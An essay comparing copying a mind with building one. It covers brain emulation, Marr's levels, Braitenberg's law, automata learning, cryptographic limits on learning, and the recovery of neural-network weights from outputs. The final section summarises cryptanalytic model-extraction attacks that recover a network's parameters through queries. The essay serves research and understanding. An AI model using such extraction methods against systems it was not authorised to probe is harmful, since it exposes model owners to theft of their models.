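# Whether reverse-engineering an existing mind is easier than building one from scratch

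## What it means to copy a mind or to build one anew

The two broad ways to make an artificial mind are to copy an existing one and to build one from scratch. Copying can mean reproducing the mind's parts or reverse-engineering it, which is learning enough about how it works to build another that does the same. Building from scratch means designing or training a new system without using any particular mind as the pattern. The comparison goes back at least to the 1940s, when researchers in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, built small devices in the hope of understanding animals by making something like them.

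A mind here is any system that takes in information and acts on it in the ways people describe as perceiving, remembering, learning or choosing. Whether a copy would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, is a separate question. The difficulty of copying a mind or building a new one depends on how much people can find out about a system from outside or inside, and how much they have to know before they can build something that does the same job.

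### Four routes

The most literal copy reproduces a brain part by part. In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how this could be done by scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it. They call the result an emulation, as distinct from a simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. If the original system has state $x(t)$ at time $t$, input $I$ and output $O$, then $x(t+1)=f(I,x(t))$ and $O(t)=g(x(t))$. A second system, with its own state $X$ and update rule $F$, simulates the original if it gives matching outputs, within some tolerance, when started in a matching state. It emulates the original only if $F$ is the same rule as $f$ after a one-to-one relabelling of the states. They relax this requirement for brains because even three neurons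 can form a chaotic circuit, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge. A brain emulation therefore only has to behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

Much of the appeal of copying a brain is that it might require little understanding of how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that it would be enough to have a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, without knowing what a given patch of cortex is for. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". But choosing what to copy still takes some understanding, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge in their roadmap. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in memory and what the processor does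 to them, but not the voltages. Its author can leave out the voltages because the computer's designers decided that only the bits would matter. The brain had no designer to make that decision, and there is no agreed list of which of its properties matter.

One can also try to recover the algorithm, the sequence of steps by which a system turns inputs into outputs, and rewrite it to suit new hardware. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, defends a version of this in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. His example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons. Neuroscientists have its wiring diagram but, after decades of work, still cannot fully explain how it functions. Yet the circuit produces a rhythm, and anyone who needs a rhythm can write one line of Python. Byrnes argues that if a brain circuit does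 something useful, people can work out what that is and write ordinary code for it, even if the circuit itself is tangled. He holds this most firmly of the neocortex, and much less firmly of the brainstem and hypothalamus, where evolution may have fitted a single instinct to hundreds of unrelated situations. The example makes his thesis look a little stronger than it is, because somebody already knew that the ganglion's useful output was a rhythm, and nobody yet knows the equivalent for most of the neocortex.

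One can also ignore how the old system works inside and train a new one until its outputs match. When both are neural networks, machine learning researchers call this distillation.

An engineer who builds a mind from scratch may borrow ideas from brains but has no particular brain to copy or check the result against. The engineer may write the rules by hand, or set a goal and let a learning procedure find a system that meets it, as when a program becomes strong at chess by playing against itself.

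Large language models fall somewhere between training on a mind's behaviour and building from scratch. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and since people wrote most of the texts, this is a kind of training on behaviour. But the texts come from millions of writers, and the model learns to continue any of them. The developers also didn't choose the questions those writers were answering, and the texts omit most of what the writers saw, or thought of and discarded. Later stages move further from copying, because developers reward the model for solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that passes its tests, whether or not a person would have done it the same way. By the definition above, these models count as built from scratch, because no particular mind serves as the original. Still, nobody could have trained them without an enormous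 record of what existing minds had produced, so their success doesn't clearly favour building over copying.

### Function, algorithm and mechanism

Each of these routes aims at a system that does the same thing as a mind, or the same sort of thing, and "the same" is ambiguous. David Marr, who studied vision, argued in *Vision* (1982) that one has to understand an information-processing machine at three levels to understand it completely. His example is a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition suits the job because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles changes the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. According to Marr, those conditions together define addition. The middle level is a way of writing numbers and an algorithm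 for working on them, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying where necessary. The bottom level is the hardware, which may be cogs or transistors.

Comparing a copy with its original requires something narrower than Marr's top level, which here is called the input-output function. This is the complete list of which output a system gives for each input, leaving out the reasons. The bottom level is called the mechanism, and it consists of the physical or numerical parts that carry out the algorithm and how they affect one another. The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used four, with separate levels for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms and for realising those mechanisms in hardware.

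There are several ways to multiply 23 by 17. Long multiplication splits 17 into 10 and 7, works out 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 10 = 230, and adds them to get 391. Another method needs only halving, doubling and adding. It starts with 17 and 23 side by side, then repeatedly halves the left number, dropping any remainder, and doubles the right one, until the left reaches 1. The left column runs 17, 8, 4, 2, 1 and the right column 23, 46, 92, 184, 368. Adding the right-hand numbers that stand beside an odd number gives 23 + 368 = 391. This works because 17 is 16 + 1. A third method is to look up the answer in row 23, column 17 of a table of products worked out beforehand.

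Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, whatever happens inside them. For multiplying whole numbers from 0 to 99, long multiplication, doubling and the table are functionally equivalent, so nobody who sees only the questions and answers can tell them apart. The table has 10,000 entries, all within that range, so it can't answer 123 × 17. A table for numbers of up to ten digits would need $10^{20}$ entries, whereas long multiplication can handle any two such numbers with at most a hundred single-digit products and some adding. A copy that matches its original on every question tried so far may therefore still lack the method needed to answer a new one.

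Timings and mistakes can also distinguish the methods. With doubling, multiplying 23 by 16 leaves one number to write down at the end and multiplying it by 15 leaves four to add up, while long multiplication takes about the same work for both. Somebody using long multiplication for 23 × 17 who forgets to carry in 23 × 7 writes 141 instead of 161 and gets 371 instead of 391, whereas a misprint in a multiplication table affects only one product. Marr used this kind of evidence because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Experiments on human perception convinced him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their 1976 algorithm for stereo vision, which matches the two eyes' images to find depth, and that their 1979 algorithm was roughly right. Their account of what the brain computes had not changed in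 between. This evidence goes beyond functional equivalence, since a timing is not an output and a machine that makes mistakes is no longer functionally equivalent to one that doesn't.

The same algorithm can also run on very different hardware. A child adding on paper and the cash register may follow the same steps. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that runs the standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that many different physical systems can realise the same function or state of mind. This both helps and hinders anyone who wants to copy a mind. Every route that ends in a computer depends on it, since no computer could have a mind if minds required neurons. But the more mechanisms could produce a given behaviour, the less one can learn from the behaviour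 about which of them is at work. Sometimes that does not matter, as with the line of Python that stands in for the lobster's ganglion and produces the same rhythm without following any of the same steps.

### Black boxes and open ones

With black-box access, one can only choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, describes minds as black boxes that we all try to understand from outside. With white-box access, one can also read, and perhaps change, the system's internal parts. Brains fall in between, because neuroscientists can record from some neurons in a living animal or map the wiring of dead tissue, but cannot read everything in a working brain at once. The developers of a trained neural network have white-box access, since they can read every number in it, change any of them, and run the network again.

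Researchers still call neural networks black boxes, but in a different sense, which Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Even when anyone can download a network's weights (the learned numbers that fix how strongly the units affect one another), people cannot see what the network is doing by inspecting them. In Marr's terms, white-box access supplies the mechanism, but researchers still have to find the algorithm. Davies and Khakzar rightly count it as a trivial use of Marr's levels to say that the algorithm is the long series of multiplications and additions the network performs, since the same description would fit every network of that design, whatever it had learned. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, sketch a more useful answer for a language model that completes sentences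 grammatically. The algorithm might be to locate the subject, determine whether it is singular or plural, and then choose the verb to match. The mechanism would be a particular set of units that encode the subject's number.

Many people in this field compare their work to recovering a program from its compiled form, the machine instructions that a computer runs. The comparison is only partial, because programmers organise their code in ways that make sense to people, and designs found by a search procedure usually aren't organised that way. Byrnes describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit of 37 logic gates on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit performed a task that looked impossible for so few components. Some of its transistors worked as something other than on-off switches, and it ran differently on chips that were nominally identical. A list of the gates and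 their connections, which is what most people would mean by the design, would not have explained how it worked.

### Braitenberg's law

The best-known argument that building is easier comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes a series of imaginary machines, the simplest of which has a single sensor driving a single motor. Another has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of two rear wheels, and more light makes a motor run faster. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp to the right speeds up the right wheel and the machine turns away. If the wires are crossed, the machine turns towards the lamp and speeds towards it. An onlooker soon starts to talk of fear and aggression. Shalizi's *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy* recounts how Braitenberg then adds threshold devices, association and foresight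 until describing the machines in mental terms becomes irresistible.

Braitenberg drew his "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from these machines. According to this law, it is easier to invent a machine that behaves in a certain way than to guess a machine's structure from its behaviour. In a passage that Chialvo (2008) quotes in *Emergent complexity*, he explained that analysis is a kind of induction, which requires searching for the way, while invention resembles deduction, which follows a straight path. He added that, as a psychological consequence, "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity."

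The robot "tortoises" that W. Grey Walter first built in 1948 illustrate that last remark. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering* describes them in detail. Each had two radio tubes, a light sensor, a touch sensor and two motors. In dim light the tortoise drove forward while its steering slowly turned. In moderate light the steering stopped, so it kept going towards the light, and in bright light the steering ran at double speed and it veered off. Each tortoise also carried a lamp, and in front of a mirror it was drawn to its own reflected light and jigged about. Grey Walter wrote that the same behaviour in an animal might be accepted as a sign of some self-awareness. Much of the behaviour's complexity came from the mirror, and an observer who looks for all of it inside the machine will imagine far too much machinery.

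The vehicles and tortoises are weaker evidence for the law itself, because their makers were free to choose the behaviour. Braitenberg claims only that it is easy to make little machines that do "certain tricks", and he grants that they often do more than anyone planned. Such surprises are welcome when exploring what simple wiring can do. But someone who needs a particular behaviour, such as holding a conversation, has to search among possible designs, just as someone analysing an existing mind has to search among possible explanations, and there is no reason to assume that the search for a design is short.

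People also state the law in two ways that are not equivalent. Shalizi compares designing a mechanism to do something with figuring out how nature does it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, compares predicting the behaviour of a system one has built with working out the machinery of a black box from its observed behaviour. Dennett's version leaves out the work of designing the machinery. It also allows the analyst only black-box access, which is the hardest case for analysis.

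Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, tried analysis on a system whose inner workings were almost fully open to them. They built one of Braitenberg's vehicles out of Lego, gave it two ultrasonic eyes, and fed the signals to a network of living cortical neurons in a dish. A program steered the robot according to the order in which eight of those neurons first fired after each stimulus, and the robot avoided every obstacle over 1,500 seconds. They then took the role of a physiologist who wrongly believes that what matters is the network's overall firing rate, regardless of which neuron fires. A classifier trained on that rate identified which eye had triggered the response with an accuracy of 0.9. They ask how many physiologists would look for another explanation after such a result.

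The experiment is a fair warning about a common method, though it does not measure how hard the problem was. The classifier showed that the firing rate carries information about the eye, but not that anything uses that information. Scrambling the order of firing while keeping the overall rate the same would have exposed the mistake, as would reading the steering program. The experiment also did not include anyone trying to invent a comparable robot from scratch, so it did not test the comparison central to Braitenberg's law.

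The law is therefore a claim to test, and it combines two inferences whose difficulty can vary independently. The first goes from behaviour to algorithm. The prospects for recovering and rewriting a mind's algorithm depend on how far one can narrow down the steps it follows from what it does, and perhaps from a view of its parts. The second goes from algorithm to behaviour, predicting the outputs from the steps without carrying them out. Braitenberg and Dennett treat this as the downhill direction, but some processes may be computationally irreducible, which means that no method reaches their later states in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Designers who cannot foresee what a design will do have to build it and watch it run, instead of rejecting bad designs on paper.

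## Inferring a machine from its answers alone

Inferring an algorithm from behaviour is easiest to study in a machine with a finite number of internal states. The machine takes in one symbol at a time, which determines the next state in combination with the current one. The output depends only on the state the machine has reached. A turnstile, for example, has two states and two inputs. A coin unlocks it, a push locks it again, and the output is whether the bar is free to move.

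Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, asked in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) what someone could learn about a machine like this by pressing its buttons and watching its lights. If there is no limit on the number of states, no experiment can determine which machine is in the box. Suppose someone presses a thousand buttons and finds a machine that would explain every light. A bigger machine could behave identically while counting the presses, then do something different at press 1,001. The same problem remains however many buttons the person presses.

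A limit on the number of states changes this. If two machines with at most $n$ states each ever respond differently, they do so on some sequence of fewer than $2n$ symbols. This follows from sorting the states of both machines into groups by their output, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members go to different groups after the same symbol. Each round either adds a group or ends the sorting, and $2n$ states can't form more than $2n$ groups. So an experimenter who knows the limit, and can restart the machine, only has to try every sequence shorter than $2n$. With two buttons, that is 1,048,575 sequences for at most ten states and about 1.1 trillion for at most twenty.

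Even then the experimenter recovers only the input-output function and the smallest machine that has it. A turnstile with two locked states that behave identically would look the same as an ordinary one. If the experimenter has only a single copy that can't be reset, Moore's positive result covers only machines that can get from any state to any other. In other machines, one press may make some states permanently unreachable. People are closer to the case without resets, since nobody can return a person to the state she was in before she heard the question.

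Moore used machines that work like combination locks to show how bad the worst case is. Such a lock might have two buttons and a combination of forty presses. Each correct press moves it forward one state, a wrong press sends it back to the start, and a light comes on only in the last of its 41 states. A failed attempt doesn't reveal how many presses were right. There are $2^{40}$ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and each press can finish testing at most one new combination. Somebody pressing once a second might need 35,000 years, and every extra state doubles the time.

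### Angluin's L* algorithm

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L*, a method for identifying finite-state machines that read a string of symbols and answer yes or no. The number of questions it needs grows as a modest power of the machine's size instead of doubling with each added state. The learner can ask for the machine's answer to any string, or propose a complete machine and ask whether it is right. A teacher either confirms the proposal or gives a counterexample, a string on which the proposal and the real machine disagree.

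The learner records the answers in a table. Each row is for a string that leads to some state, and each column is for a string to add afterwards, so each entry is the answer for the two strings joined together. If two rows differ, their strings must lead to different states, because the same continuation produced different answers. The upper rows are for the strings the learner uses to represent states. The lower rows are for those strings with one more symbol on the end, and they show where that symbol leads from each state.

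The write-up "L* Algorithm", which adapts Angluin's paper, gives the procedure in seventeen lines of pseudocode. In outline, the learner has to:

1. Check that every lower row matches some upper row. If one doesn't, it leads to a new state, so move it to the upper part and ask about its extensions.
2. Check that upper rows that look alike still look alike after one more symbol. If they don't, add a column for the continuation that separates them.
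3. When the table passes both checks, propose a machine with one state for each distinct upper row.
4. If the teacher gives a counterexample, add it and all its beginnings to the upper rows, and go back to the checks.

Suppose the hidden machine answers yes when a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. The learner starts with the empty string as the only upper row, and asks about the empty string, a and b. The answers are yes, no and yes. The row for a matches nothing above it, so the learner moves it up and asks about aa and ab. This completes the table, which needs only one column of answers:

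| Part of table | String | Answer with nothing added | State it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes | even |
| Upper | a | no | odd |
| Lower | b | yes | even |
| Lower | aa | yes | even |
| Lower | ab | no | odd |

The learner can work out the whole machine from these five answers. The letter a switches the machine between its two states, and the letter b leaves the state unchanged. The learner proposes this machine, and the teacher confirms it.

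The teacher had little to do in that example. Suppose instead that the machine answers yes only when the number of a's is three more than a multiple of four. The empty string, a and b all get the answer no, so the table passes both checks with a single state, and the learner proposes a machine that always answers no. The teacher might give aaa as a counterexample. The learner adds a, aa and aaa to the upper rows and finds that the empty string and aa have the same row, but that their rows differ once an a is added to each. It adds a column to distinguish them. The empty string and a then show the same problem, so the learner adds another column. The table now has four distinct upper rows, and the learner proposes the right machine.

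Every wrong proposal leads to at least one new state, so the learner can make at most $n-1$ wrong proposals about a machine with $n$ states. With $k$ symbols and counterexamples no longer than $m$, the table needs at most $(k+1)\,n\,(n+m(n-1))$ entries. For the forty-press lock, if the teacher always gives the shortest counterexample, this comes to about 200,000 questions instead of a trillion. The saving comes from the teacher, because the learner first proposes a lock whose light never comes on, and the only possible counterexample is a string that opens the lock, so the teacher has to reveal the combination.

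Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls the two kinds of question membership queries and equivalence queries. Nobody could answer an equivalence query about a mind, because a person doesn't know her own list of states and an observer can't compare a proposed copy with her on every possible input. Membership queries are also idealised, because L* restarts the machine before each string, whereas a person remembers the last question. Engineers can restart software, however, and Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, reports many applications of L* in designing and checking systems, though scaling it remains a challenge.

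A more realistic substitute for the teacher is to test the proposal on random inputs. If it agrees with the original on all 300 random inputs, we can be about 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs of that kind. L* still works with this test, but it guarantees only a copy that is probably almost right. A random string of forty presses has a one in a trillion chance of opening the lock, so the proposal that the light never comes on would pass, and it would be almost right. An almost-right copy of a mind may be good enough, unless people care about the rare inputs, such as emergencies.

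### Turing's challenge

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a small machine that he thought nobody could work out from its answers. He was replying to the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. Turing agreed that no such set of rules exists. But he argued that there might still be laws of behaviour, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him, and that failing to find these laws would not show that they don't exist.

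If it did show that, he argued, then an observer should be able to learn enough about any machine with distinct states within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", to predict what it does. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. It took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for any untried number.

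Trying every input would take about 630 million years, since there are $10^{16}$ sixteen-digit numbers, counting those that start with zeros, and each takes two seconds. In Turing's thousand years, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies, less than two millionths of the total, and would have to find a pattern to predict the rest.

Turing did not prove that his challenge was impossible to meet. *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, opens with that challenge and shows that small programs can defeat any efficient observer, provided that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, because recovering the primes from their product seems to be far harder.

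Their construction starts from a generator $G$ that stretches a random string of $k$ bits into $2k$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Earlier work had shown how to build such a generator from any one-way function. $G_0$ is the first half of the generator's output, and $G_1$ is the second half. Each function is defined by a secret key $x$ of $k$ bits. To compute its reply to a $k$-bit input, one starts with $x$ and reads the input one bit at a time, applying $G_0$ for each 0 and $G_1$ for each 1. For $k=3$, the reply to the input 101 is $G_1(G_0(G_1(x)))$. The possible computations form a tree that branches at every bit of the input, with the key at its root and the replies at its leaves. For $k=128$ there are $2^{128}$ leaves, but someone who has the key can compute any of these replies by running $G$ 128 times.

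An observer without the key can query the function as often as time allows and then choose a new input to be tested on. The observer sees the correct reply and a random string, in random order. Goldreich and colleagues proved that no efficient observer, meaning one whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$, can pick out the correct reply noticeably more than half the time. The proof uses a series of intermediate trees, in which the strings at one level are truly random and $G$ produces everything below them. A test that could distinguish the real function from a random one could also distinguish two neighbouring trees in this series, and therefore $G$'s output from random bits, which contradicts the assumption about $G$.

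The same paper compares the problem to physics. The observer in the exam fails despite having three advantages that might make physics look manageable: simple laws, a free choice of experiments, and permission to settle for approximate laws. The result covers families of functions with longer and longer keys, so it leaves open whether somebody could have cracked Turing's own program. It also depends on an unproved assumption. Bogdanov and Rosen explain in *Pseudorandom Functions* that functions of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions do. That requires at least that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but cannot be found efficiently.

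### How simple a hard machine can be

Pseudorandom functions are short programs, but they may be unlike anything a mind contains. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), looked for the simplest machines that are hard to learn. Their learner sees random examples instead of choosing questions, and succeeds if its predictions are even slightly better than guessing. They showed that this is still too hard, in the worst case, when the machine is a logical formula, a finite-state machine, or a threshold circuit with only a few layers, which is a simplified kind of neural network. The result holds for any form of answer that can be used to make predictions efficiently.

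The argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the method for decrypting them secret. In RSA, a widely used system, she publishes a number $N$, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent $e$. With $N=33$ and $e=3$, the message 4 becomes 31, because $4^3=64$ leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Alice decrypts it with her secret exponent, 7, because $31^7$ leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each one gives her an example of correct decryption, such as 31 becoming 4. If she could learn decryption from these examples, she could read messages sent to Alice. Yet decryption is simple for anyone who has the secret exponent.

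Kearns and Valiant assume that nobody can efficiently invert RSA, factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4), or tell whether a number is a square modulo a product of two large unknown primes. An efficient learner for any of these kinds of machine would refute all three assumptions. A large quantum computer would also refute them, because it could factor products of two large primes, so the results apply to learners that run on ordinary computers.

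L* can still learn finite-state machines efficiently because it chooses its questions. Being able to ask about particular strings makes a hard problem easy, even when random tests replace the teacher. But *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, shows under the same assumptions that choosing the questions doesn't make logical formulas or shallow threshold circuits easy to learn. It also doesn't help with a machine that answers yes only when every finite-state machine in a list does.

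### Why a mind might be easier

These are all worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works for every machine of a given kind, and the machines on which the learner fails contain a secret that somebody chose at random and deliberately scrambled. Natural selection doesn't obviously favour brains like that. An animal that has learned to avoid one snake does better if it also avoids similar snakes, so its response to one input is usually evidence about its response to others. In a pseudorandom function, by contrast, changing a single bit of the input produces an output that looks unrelated.

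Hiding a pattern is also quite hard. One old method for generating random-looking numbers multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Goldreich and colleagues note that someone who sees the sequence can easily compute the next number without knowing any of the constants. Even RSA has a regularity that an observer could exploit, because decrypting the product of two coded messages gives the product of the originals. But Bogdanov and Rosen point out that candidates for one-way functions are plentiful, since almost any process that is typically hard to reverse will do. So a system could be hard to infer even if nobody intended it to be, though this is probably rare in behaviour that has to be useful.

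A mind can contain secrets that its answers don't reveal. A person could memorise a password, use it as the key to a pseudorandom function and, with enough patience, work out her replies on paper. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient questioner could predict those replies unless she revealed the password, so no efficient general method can make an exact functional equivalent of a person from her answers. But a copy without the password would still be a good copy for most purposes.

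### What prior assumptions buy

Moore's argument shows that anyone who infers a machine from its answers has to assume something about it. One natural assumption is that the machine runs a short program. Suppose each of Turing's 1,000 units held one binary digit, giving at most $2^{1000}$ possible programs. A program that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has a chance of at most $0.99^m$ of passing $m$ random tests. The chance that at least one such program passes is therefore at most $2^{1000}\times 0.99^m$, which falls below 1% when $m$ is about 70,000. Turing's machine could have given that many replies in 39 hours. If each unit held forty digits, the replies needed would have taken about two months.

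So the observer could have had enough evidence well within the thousand years. The difficulty is finding the program that fits it, because there are $2^{1000}$ possibilities, or about $10^{301}$, and no computer could check more than a negligible fraction of them. Assuming a short program therefore reduces the data needed, but not necessarily the computation. Bogdanov and Rosen make the same point about pseudorandom functions. In principle, a number of random samples proportional to the length of the key is enough to learn one, but no efficient learner can do the computation.

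Assumptions about structure can reduce both the examples and the computation a learner needs. Suppose an animal responds only when certain features are present and certain others are absent. With 100 features there are $3^{100}$ possible rules, or about $5\times10^{47}$, because each feature may be required, forbidden or irrelevant. The learner can avoid searching through them by starting with all 200 conditions, "present" and "absent" for each feature, and crossing out every condition that fails in a case where the animal responded. By the same calculation as before, about 11,500 random examples are enough for 99% accuracy, and the computation is trivial. Kearns and Valiant list rules of this kind among the first proved to be efficiently learnable.

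They also describe a case in which imitating a machine is easier than recovering its design. Suppose an animal responds if A and B are both present, or if C and D are. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that finding a rule of this form, with two alternatives, is NP-hard in general, which means that an efficient method would also solve every problem in NP efficiently. But the same behaviour can be described another way: the animal responds if at least one stimulus is present from each of the pairs A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. A learner allowed to use descriptions of this second form can find one efficiently. That description predicts the animal's responses just as well, even if its brain works more like the original rule.

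The learner still needs to know what kind of structure to assume, and the answers alone may not show it. For brains, anatomy could provide some of that knowledge. For an artificial neural network, the developers may have published the layout and kept only the weights secret. Researchers have recovered the weights of some networks from their outputs, although shallow threshold circuits are hard to learn in the worst case.

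## Recovering a neural network's weights from its outputs

The simplest neural networks consist of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results to a number called its bias, and puts the total through a fixed function called the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Its graph is flat for negative totals and a rising straight line for positive ones, with a kink at zero where the two parts meet. These kinks usually also appear in the output of the whole network, where an outsider can find them.

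Take a network with one input and two ReLU units in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output:

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$$

Someone who doesn't know this formula, but can ask for the output at any $x$, will find three straight pieces:

| Range of x | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 to 1 | −x − 2 | −1 |
| above 1 | x − 4 | 1 |

The slope falls by 1 at $x=-2$ and rises by 2 at $x=1$, so a different unit switches at each point and contributes that change in slope. The observer can locate a kink without sampling it directly, because two outputs from each straight piece determine its line, and neighboring lines meet at the kink. Here, the lines $-x-2$ and $x-4$ meet at $x=1$.

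A network's outputs don't show the order in which the designer listed its units. They also don't show how a unit's strength is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights, because $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is the same as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$. *Normal Alignment* (2026) points out that if a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number, the next layer can compensate, but it can't if the number is negative, because the unit would then be active on inputs where it used to be inactive.

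A kink alone doesn't reveal that sign. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ slopes down to $x=1$ and is flat afterwards, so its slope also rises by 2 there. It differs from $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ only by a straight line, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-u$. In the example, the flat piece on the far left determines the sign if the network has just two hidden units and an output bias, since reversing either or both units would tilt that piece. If there were spare units to supply the missing straight line, the sign would be undetermined. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe this ambiguity for networks with one hidden layer and nonnegative inputs. The kinks, the change of slope at each, and the formula for one straight piece determine the function, but each kink can come from a unit with either sign, as long as units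 that are always active supply the missing straight line.

Sometimes a network's outputs don't determine the sign of a unit's input weights, even when the network has no spare units. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Its two changes of slope cancel, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)+1$ produces the same ramp with both units reversed. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a third version, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))$, which has two hidden layers, so an observer can't always work out the number of layers from the function. By translating networks into a logic in which truth takes any value from 0 to 1, they found all the rules for rewriting one ReLU network as an equivalent one, apart from degenerate cases. Networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped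 activation, are much less ambiguous. Their only redundancies come from reordering units and from the identity $\tanh(-t)=-\tanh(t)$.

### From one kink to a whole network

The output of a ReLU network with two inputs resembles a folded sheet of paper. Each first-layer unit makes a straight fold along the line where its total input is zero. A second-layer unit receives signals that are already folded, so its own fold changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer fold. When two folds cross and only one bends, the bent fold belongs to the later unit.

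The earliest uniqueness theorems concerned networks with smooth activations. As Grillo and Montúfar (2026) recount in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Héctor Sussmann gave conditions in 1992 under which networks with S-shaped activations and no redundant units have unique weights. Charles Fefferman showed in 1994 that the output of a tanh network can determine its layout as well as its weights. Both results hold only up to unavoidable symmetries, and Fefferman's assumes exact knowledge of the whole function, which no finite list of outputs provides.

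David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used the folds to reconstruct ReLU networks in 2020. People often took their theorem to be broader than it is. Grillo and Montúfar point out that it shows uniqueness only among networks that meet certain geometric conditions, and that it does not determine the sign of each unit in the last hidden layer.

In the same year, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov recovered networks of the size used to read handwritten digits. Their attack varies the input along a straight line and measures the output's slope by comparing outputs at very close points. The slope changes where a unit in the network switches on or off. At that point, the attacker measures the change in slope along each input separately. If it is 3 for the first input and −6 for the second, the unit's weights for them are in the ratio 1 to −2. Once the attacker also knows the overall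 sign of each unit's weights, they can calculate the first layer's outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

Their search for the signs took exponential time, which limited it to small networks. Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2024. They extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters (weights and biases), according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). One of their techniques, neuron wiggling, nudges the input so that a chosen unit's total changes as much as possible. The output should change more on the side of the kink where the unit is active, because an inactive unit passes nothing on.

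These successes are consistent with the cryptographic results on machines that are hard to learn, because those results concern the worst case. The attackers also had precise numerical outputs, while the learners in those results had only yes-or-no answers. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues attacked networks that reveal only their final label, the number of queries stayed manageable but the running time was exponential.

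### Which networks have unique weights

Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem covers every layout whose input and hidden layers each have at least two units. Each such layout has some weight settings that are identifiable, meaning that any other setting of that layout with the same function differs only in the order and positive scaling of its units. These identifiable settings form an open set, so any sufficiently small change to the weights of one gives another identifiable setting.

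Grillo and Montúfar build a network layer by layer so that every fold from one layer crosses every fold from the next. They keep at least one unit in each later layer active for every input in the region under study, because a layer with no active units would hide the folds from earlier layers. They then show that almost any other network that computes the same function must have the same folds, and they find an open set where the remaining exceptions don't occur.

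The word "most" in their title refers to layouts, and they leave open what share of the possible weight settings is identifiable. They also construct an open set of weight settings that are not identifiable even though no unit is superfluous. For example, suppose two units in the last hidden layer are always active and produce $u$ and $v$, and the network's two outputs use $3u+v$ and $u+2v$. If the first unit is replaced with one that produces $u'=u+0.1v$, the outputs can be written as $3u'+0.7v$ and $u'+1.9v$, the same as before. Any other small number would work in place of 0.1, so infinitely many networks are equivalent, even though removing either unit would change at least one output.

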